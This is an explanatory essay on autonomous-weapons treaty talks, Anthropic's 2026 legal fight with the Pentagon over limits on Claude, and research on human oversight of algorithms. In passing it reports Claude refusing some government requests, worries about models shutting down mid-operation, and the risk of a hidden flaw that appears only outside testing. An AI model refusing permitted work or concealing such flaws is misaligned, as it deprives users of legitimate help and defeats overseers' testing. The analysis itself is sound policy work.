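States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to spend ten days in 2022 considering "possible measures".

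The next review conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026), but opponents blocked the proposal.

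The conference instead gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how to apply the law of war to these weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The agreement itself places no new restrictions on any weapon.

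The parties have still gone further than they had in 2021, because they have now agreed to produce an instrument of some kind. Support for a treaty has also grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law in 2021, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that expressed support for a treaty during the 2026 conference.

More states supported a resolution in October 2026 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Anews reports that the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. An instrument can take forms other than a binding treaty, so some of the 163 may not be committed to one. The vote shows that most governments want negotiations, but it cannot force the CCW to begin them.

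### Why states disagree about a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity to begin negotiations immediately. Such a ban would replace some of the law's open questions with fixed rules. For example, a commander would not have to judge whether an autonomous weapon could recognise a surrendering soldier, because using it to target soldiers would be prohibited.

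Campaigners mainly argue that a protocol is urgent. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for one within a year. They argued that the experts had already identified its elements and that armies could come to depend on the weapons while negotiations continued. The UN human rights office added that unless states prohibited weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

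The News International's *'Killer robots'* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that Russian procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Reports of the conference give few details of the three governments' reasons, but in earlier rounds of the talks all three argued that the existing law of war was adequate. American and Israeli diplomats also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and reduce civilian harm, and Russian diplomats objected to restricting weapons that states had not yet defined.

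The United States also has military reasons. In his June memorandum, Trump wrote that competitors were developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. A government that believes this may fear that a treaty would restrain only the states that obeyed it.

The argument that existing law is adequate is correct about which principles apply but less convincing about how to apply them. States can accept all three rules and still disagree about whether a two-hour search is too long. Particular autonomous weapons may prove to reduce civilian harm, but that would support a treaty that permits those weapons and restricts others, which is how the ICRC's proposal is structured.

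The worry about cheating is harder to answer, because the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its settings. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. An inspector examining the drone in a warehouse could not easily tell how its owner would use it in war. Records of how the weapon selected each target, like those in the Senate draft, would help, but few armies would willingly show them to an enemy.

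Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, or start an independent process like the ones that produced the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. No single state could block a text by either route, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either of those treaties. If supporters stay within the CCW, they may get an instrument that includes the main military powers, but any of the CCW's 128 parties could still prevent it from being binding.

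## Can an AI company limit what a military does with its model?

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, but a company that supplies AI to an army can try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, did this with the US Department of Defense. When the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits, the company kept two, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

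Claude is a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on huge amounts of text. It can analyse documents, write code and, when given access to other software, carry out tasks by itself.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these limits were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

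That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

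A military operation added to the tension. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Lin's order notes that Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon Anthropic did not object to it.

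On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly two days later.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that this happened only hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes in early March. On 4 March Michael emailed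 Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
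| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands |

In California, Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

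Lin based her finding of unlawful retaliation largely on what the officials had said. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because of its hostility "through the press". Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage, since it kept negotiating and later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model. She blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

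In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulating it. The 2018 law did not require a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

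The majority said the two rulings can coexist because the statutes define the risk differently. That explains why the courts disagreed about the designations, but not why they considered much the same events and reached opposite conclusions about whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

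Critics say the majority read the 2018 law too broadly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Anthropic says the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The worry is reasonable because most software restricts what its users can do. But the definition is only one of the law's conditions, and the secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

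Neither ruling has ended the dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

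### Failure, refusal and breach of contract

The Pentagon mainly argues that soldiers cannot depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task. The majority accepted this as a serious concern. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

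The argument conflates three problems that have different causes. Suppose a commander used a language model to control a drone searching a valley for rocket launchers.

| Problem | What happens | Who would notice | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | The model mistakes a lorry for a launcher and attacks it | Perhaps nobody | A more accurate model, or tighter limits on its use |
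| Refusal | The model finds a launcher but does not attack, because of its training | Anyone watching the drone | Different training, or tests that reveal the refusal |
| Contractual bar | The model attacks the launcher, and the Pentagon has broken its contract | Anthropic, if someone tells it | A different contract or supplier |

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon are "purely contractual", according to Lin's order, so they cannot make an operation fail halfway through. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government later dropped that claim.

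Refusals are a real problem, however. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. A contract clause allowing all lawful uses would not have prevented those refusals, because they came from the model and its safeguards. Training a model never to refuse also would not make it better at distinguishing a lorry from a launcher.

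A refusal is usually easier to notice than a misidentification. If a model declines to analyse a video, the analyst knows at once and can do the work another way, whereas a wrong label looks just like a correct one. Noticing a refusal helps little when a ship's crew has only seconds to respond to a missile, and it helps less with an autonomous weapon because there may be nobody ready to take over.

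The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, but testing cannot rule out a secret change, because someone could design a flaw to appear only in conditions the testers are unlikely to try. The same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

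Michael's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations came from a meeting in December 2025. He said the company's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to either limit. Lin treated this as an offer to relax a ban, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in operations. Still, Michael had good reason to object, because a commander with minutes to act could not rely on reaching a supplier by phone.

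That is a reason to buy different software for those tasks, but it does not show that Anthropic would sabotage the tasks it had agreed to support. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, similarly argued in court that if Claude does not meet the government's needs, it can choose not to buy Claude.

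### Are general-purpose models ready to select targets?

Anthropic's claim that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons deserves some weight, because the company risked losing a valuable customer by making it. But Amodei based the claim on Anthropic's own training and tests, and the Pentagon did not have to accept it. Lin did not need to decide whether the claim was correct.

Facts that the government did not dispute support his caution. Lin's order records that language models, including Claude, can respond in ways that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgements in their training data. The risks are greater when a model acts with little or no human supervision, as it would in an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires such a weapon to act as its commander intends.

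This general point about language models does not show how often Claude would attack the wrong target. It is also weak evidence about simpler systems, because software that only detects military radars has far fewer ways to exceed its instructions than a model that can write code and use other programs. Amodei's argument therefore supports keeping today's general-purpose models from selecting and attacking targets alone, which is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

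Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could weaken as models improve, since Amodei said only that such weapons were beyond what "today's technology" could do safely and reliably. Its objection to mass surveillance would probably grow stronger, because a more capable model could piece together more about people's lives.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January 2026 order applied to every company selling AI services to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. According to an article quoted in Lin's order, Amodei told his staff in a memo that a "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, so the memo is poor evidence of OpenAI's terms.

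If OpenAI did agree to such a layer, the comparison with Anthropic is awkward for the Pentagon. A safety layer is usually software that checks or blocks requests, so it could interrupt a task in a way that Anthropic's contractual limits could not. A company that built one might also be "manipulating" its product under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading.

A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon decide how to use its model within the law, even though the developer may not think the model is fit for every lawful use. Some people who build these models seem uncomfortable with how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, which refused those terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company.

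Few companies could afford to follow Anthropic's example. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what their armed forces do. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and the next company to impose limits might have worse reasons. A supplier with factories in China, for example, might forbid using its model to defend Taiwan.

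This is a good argument against letting companies direct military operations, but a weaker one for making them sell a product for every lawful purpose. A "lawful purpose" standard also protects people only as far as the law does. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress, and Amodei complained that the law on surveillance had not kept up.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but does not want companies to set the limits either. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, the EFF's Matthew Guariglia argues that Americans' exposure to surveillance should not depend on private negotiations between a few powerful people in the military and an AI company. He blames Congress for failing to pass laws that protect privacy.

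The EFF and Hegseth therefore agree that a supplier's contract should not decide how the military uses a model, but the EFF wants the legislature to restrict the executive. Such a law would protect people better than Anthropic's contract, which covered only the Pentagon's use of Claude, because it would apply to any model the Pentagon bought.

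## What makes human oversight effective?

Many governments let public bodies use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world that take this approach. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice. Others require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that officials understand the system and have the authority to overrule it.

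These rules protect people only if a reviewer can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green found that most of the evidence suggested reviewers cannot, and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies require. He more recently pointed out in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have many cases and little time. He also thinks the policies themselves cause harm, because a promise of human review can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and let suppliers and agencies avoid accountability for the damage. The Home Office, for example, defended its biased search software by saying that trained officers check every result.

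The London police are one of Green's examples. In early trials of live facial recognition, officers had to judge each alert before anyone stopped the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed six of the trials for an independent report in 2019, analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Police stopped the other 22, and 14 were the wrong person. The software has improved a great deal since, but the officers accepted these false matches with the photographs in front of them.

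Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. At present, critics usually have to show that human oversight has failed, often after someone has been jailed overnight.

Armed forces could not hold public hearings on a classified targeting system, but legislators with security clearance could examine the evidence. Green's proposal might also delay a system that would do better than the unaided officials it is meant to help. That risk is a reason to compare the system directly with unaided officials, which the proposal would at least require.

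### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame for something they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

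One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators judged it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe involved and kept the reactor running.

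The operators who confirmed Patriot's wrong labels in 2003 were in a similar position. The Detroit detective whom police leaders blamed for Porcha Woodruff's arrest was too, to some extent, though a detective has far more time than a missile crew to look for other evidence.

The idea can also lead people to excuse an operator's real mistakes. Elish opens with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have done her job better, but the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

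Overseers may notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with a drone's crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. If an army gives its operators no real choice, they may therefore be blamed for mistakes but feel little responsibility for preventing them.

### Four conditions

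Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that people can do this only if they meet four conditions. They need "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation; "causal power", meaning the ability to change the outcome; the self-control to choose an action and carry it out; and intentions that fit the role.

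The table applies these conditions to the officer with an alert on her phone and the operator whose software has recommended a strike on a lorry.

| | The officer | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | She can see both photographs clearly and knows how old the custody picture is | He can see the original video and when it was recorded, as well as the software's label |
| Power over the outcome | She can let the man go without her sergeant overruling her | If he rejects the lorry, it stays off the list |
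| Self-control | She has time to think and is not exhausted | He can keep his attention on the screen and act on his decision |
| Fitting intentions | She cares about not stopping a stranger as well as about catching the robber | He wants to spare the farmer, even if his commander counts approved targets |

Human oversight can fail if even one condition is missing. If the operator rejects the lorry but the software puts it back in the queue for a colleague an hour later, he has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that seems to matter but doesn't. Long, dull shifts can also take away an overseer's self-control, because nobody can concentrate indefinitely on a screen where almost nothing happens.

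Overseers can have the wrong intentions without malice. If an officer's superiors judge her by her arrests, she has a reason to accept a doubtful match. Making reviewers explain their decisions might encourage care, but an operator who must file a report only when he overrides the software has an incentive to agree with it. Asking for the same short explanation either way would remove that incentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating job with some autonomy can help people stay attentive and motivated, though designers cannot stop someone who intends to do the job badly.

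Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. On this account, if an agency blames its reviewer for a mistake that he lacked the facts or the power to prevent, he was not responsible for it, and the agency did not have an effective safeguard.

The account does not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that varies with the job. A reviewer can also have a good screen and plenty of time and still miss most errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) instead defines effective oversight as oversight that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Someone has to measure that effect to know whether oversight meets this definition.

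### Measuring a reviewer

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating oversight as signal detection, a method psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint echo on a radar screen. Here the signal is an error by the system. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Their response bias is how readily they reject any recommendation, right or wrong.

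Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 30 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 107 of 900 |
| Total approved | 900 | 900 | 805 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.36 | 0 | 2.36 |

Reviewers A and B both approve 90% of the recommendations they see, but B rejects right and wrong ones at the same rate, which is no better than rejecting 10% at random. A manager who looked only at approval rates would think A and B equally careful.

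The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − *z*(share of right ones rejected), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For A, this is *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.033) = 0.524 − (−1.834), or about 2.36. For B, the two terms are equal, so *d′* is zero.

C tells good recommendations from bad ones exactly as well as A does but rejects more of them. As a result, C catches 18 more errors than A but also rejects 77 more correct recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to attack a lorry than to miss a launcher. An order to be more careful might make A perform like C, but B would need better information or more skill to perform like A, and an order wouldn't provide either.

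Ordinary records rarely include the numbers needed for this calculation. In the London trials, nobody identified the people in the 16 alerts that officers rejected. If every rejection was correct, officers caught 16 of the 30 false matches whose outcome is known, but the true figure could be lower.

An organisation can get the missing numbers by inserting cases whose answers it already knows. At airports, software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then reveals the test. A police force could mix in pairs of photographs of known lookalikes, and an army could use old footage of vehicles that it has since identified.

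A fairly small number of planted errors can distinguish a good reviewer from a useless one. If reviewer A catches 21 of 30, A's true detection rate is probably between 52% and 83% (a 95% confidence interval). If reviewer B catches 3 of 30, B's rate is probably between 3% and 26%. Ranking two reviewers of similar ability would take many more planted errors.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people checking pairs of faces also missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, although an earlier experiment found no such effect. A dependable system's errors may therefore be hard to catch partly because they are rare, and planted errors could help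 by making errors less rare.

The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or a high score will be weak evidence that reviewers can catch those mistakes. They also have to contain enough information for a careful person to find the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) notes that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer. A planted target must never reach anyone who could attack it, so the test has to end as soon as the reviewer decides.

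### What a reviewer adds, on average

The largest comparison of people working with and without AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two alone (an effect size of −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, as reviewers do. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

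These are averages over many tasks, most of which involved no arrests or attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues also used a demanding standard, testing whether a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of partnership from an overseer who takes over when the system fails and from one who detects its errors. A reviewer who stops some mistaken arrests may be worth having even if he also rejects some correct matches and lowers overall accuracy.

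### Deciding first, and forced checks

Seeing the system's answer first can sway a reviewer, so the obvious remedy is to make the reviewer decide before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. Their 199 participants had to replace ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. Ventura and colleagues, who review this work, note that such designs can also improve the joint result of the person and the AI.

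People disliked the designs that helped them most, so a police force that asked its officers which screen they preferred might choose the least helpful one. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking.

An officer who can't see the score still knows that the software classified the pair as a match, because the system sends her only matches. Her force could make receiving a pair less informative by mixing in some that scored below the threshold, which could also serve as tests with known answers. This would suit an office that reviews searches of stored images better than a street, where the person flagged may be walking away.

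Requiring people to approve an AI's output does not guarantee that they will check it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that would not proceed until a researcher had approved each main stage. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The survey does not show what they would do with real work, and a bad literature review does much less harm than a wrongful arrest. But an officer who has to tick a box marked "verified" might have the same attitude.

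A form might work better if the officer had to find out new facts to complete it, such as how far the suspect lives from the crime scene and what evidence places him there. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and the only evidence placing him at the scene was a witness who picked him from a line-up held after the facial recognition match.

### When explanations help

Explanations help most when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easier to check. Bansal and colleagues (2021), who used reviews and law-school admission questions, found instead that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues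 found no clear overall benefit from explanations in their much larger collection of studies.

The date of the custody photograph helps the officer test the match because she can allow for ageing. A heat map that highlights the eyes and jaw shows her something about the software but gives her no way to test the match. The operator would learn more from the original video than from a written statement that the vehicle has the proportions of a launcher.

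A system can also flag cases that are unlike its training data. The skin-lesion software in Ventura and colleagues' experiment did this by giving each picture a reliability score. In one example, it rated a lesion 98 out of 100 for melanoma but gave a reliability score of only 11. Every participant saw these scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores helped. In principle, an officer could learn from a low score that a confident match came from an unusually poor image.

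### Training and second reviewers

Short courses in comparing faces seem to do little to improve accuracy, though police forces and governments often mention training when they defend a human check. Towler and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 professional courses and tested four of them on 152 novices and 24 trainee practitioners. They found very weak evidence that courses of an hour or half a day improved accuracy, and weak evidence of modest gains from three-day courses. Yet 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. Training could therefore make a force's reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

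Training people on the system's mistakes looks more promising. Sterz and colleagues report that people who encounter system errors in training can become better at identifying them later. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias in a simulated flight task made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the automation did not flag.

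The same experiment compared pairs with people working alone. Pairs were just as likely to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it did not flag. This suggests that merely adding a second person, as the EU requires for biometric matches, may do little to prevent such errors.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether they work independently. Suppose two people like reviewer A each catch 70% of errors, and either can reject a recommendation. If they judge separately and their mistakes are independent, only 9 of 100 wrong recommendations get past both (0.30 × 0.30). They would also reject about 59 of the 900 right ones, compared with 30 for one reviewer. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and always agrees, 30 wrong recommendations get through, the same as with one reviewer, even though two people have approved them.

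### Errors that no single reviewer can see

In a 2025 report, the European Commission's research centre described an experiment testing whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The 1,400 participants, who worked in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany, chose job or loan applicants with advice from an AI that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their companies' interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

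Two of the four conditions for effective oversight were probably missing. Interests that compete with fairness can give an overseer unfitting intentions, and people who judge applicants one at a time see too little to recognise a pattern.

Even an overseer who has the totals may not know what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which might fail a test set by the system's supplier. But inviting one more woman would remove the gap, and it is unclear whether the employer's overseer must accept the supplier's definition of fairness. An officer reviewing one alert has even less chance of noticing that her system flags Black women too often, because someone has to look at thousands of alerts together to see that pattern.

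### Oversight by the institution

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs, as the officer does when she lets a wrongly matched stranger go. In the systemic layer, developers or analysts monitor the system over weeks or months and change it, perhaps after noticing that most false matches come from one camera. In the compliance layer, officials enforce the law and the contract. A force that relies only on the officer for oversight has just the first layer, and she cannot retrain the software or move the camera.

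Independent testing should cover the reviewer and the software together. Islam and colleagues cite research showing that a more accurate version of an AI does not always improve the joint results of the person and the AI, because people may have learned where the old version failed and the new one fails in different cases. An operator who knows that his software confuses lorries with launchers in snow will check those images. If an update fixes that fault but adds a new one in fog, he may keep checking the snow images and miss the errors in fog.

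Such testing costs money. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might cover whether a reviewer exists, has had training and can reject a recommendation. Reviewer B could meet all three criteria. A test with 30 planted errors is a cheap compromise, as long as the people who choose the cases do not report to the manager whose system is being tested.

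Logs let others check a decision later. For a face search, a useful log would contain the image, the threshold, the software version, the other candidates and their scores, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. It should also record whether the reviewer decided before or after seeing the software's result. Dillon's lawyers allege that the investigator received only one name and one score. If so, a log of the full list would at least have let someone else find the candidates he had not seen.

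Auditors can then check a random sample of approved cases instead of waiting for complaints. In 100 approvals from each reviewer, they would expect to find about three errors by reviewer A and ten by reviewer B. This works only where auditors can find out whether an approval was correct, which is usually easier after an arrest than after a strike.

Audits tend to overlook near misses, such as a wrong arrest that an officer prevented just in time. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it promptly and it did not involve an accident or a crime. A similar scheme would let officers and operators safely report that they nearly followed a bad recommendation, which they are unlikely to do if they expect to be blamed for the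 system's mistakes. Such reports can reveal a new kind of fault but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many people stay silent.

Checks on a system protect people only if someone can act on the results. A police force could decide in advance to suspend searches if the false match rate passes a set limit or if reviewers catch too few planted errors. Setting these limits beforehand matters because users will find reasons to keep a system once it is leading to arrests. The reversal of the higher match threshold on Britain's national database shows how strong the pressure from users can be. The power to suspend a system should therefore belong to someone whose own results don't depend on it.

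### The cost in speed

Much of the checking involved in oversight adds no time to the decision itself. This matters because police and armed forces buy these systems partly for their speed and might object to losing it. Testers work before anyone uses the system, software can write most of the log automatically, and auditors come afterwards. Only measures such as having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer, adding a second reviewer, and planting test cases slow down the work.

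Checking facial recognition matches more carefully often adds little delay. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in a year, so an extra minute on each would take about 35 hours across the force. At the lower threshold, about 14,000 searches of the national database a month would return a possible match, and ten more minutes on each would occupy about 17 full-time staff nationwide. Delay matters most on the street, where a minute's hesitation may let a wanted man get away.

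Organisations can also spend more time on the cases that need it. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Lång and colleagues (2023) had software score each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the higher-risk ones. Among 80,033 women, this approach found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read every scan, and required 44% fewer readings.

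Sterz and colleagues describe another way to sort cases. The software returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the only label is "launcher", it is accepted without review, but if the set contains "launcher" and "lorry", a person chooses between them. For certain tasks, restricting people's choices in this way has made decisions more accurate. But the probability is reliable only if new cases resemble the ones used to set it, so snow or an enemy's camouflage could make it unreliable. A wrong label would also go unreviewed if it were the only one in the set. For arrests and strikes, it would be safer to give single-label cases a shorter review instead of none, and to audit some of them at random.

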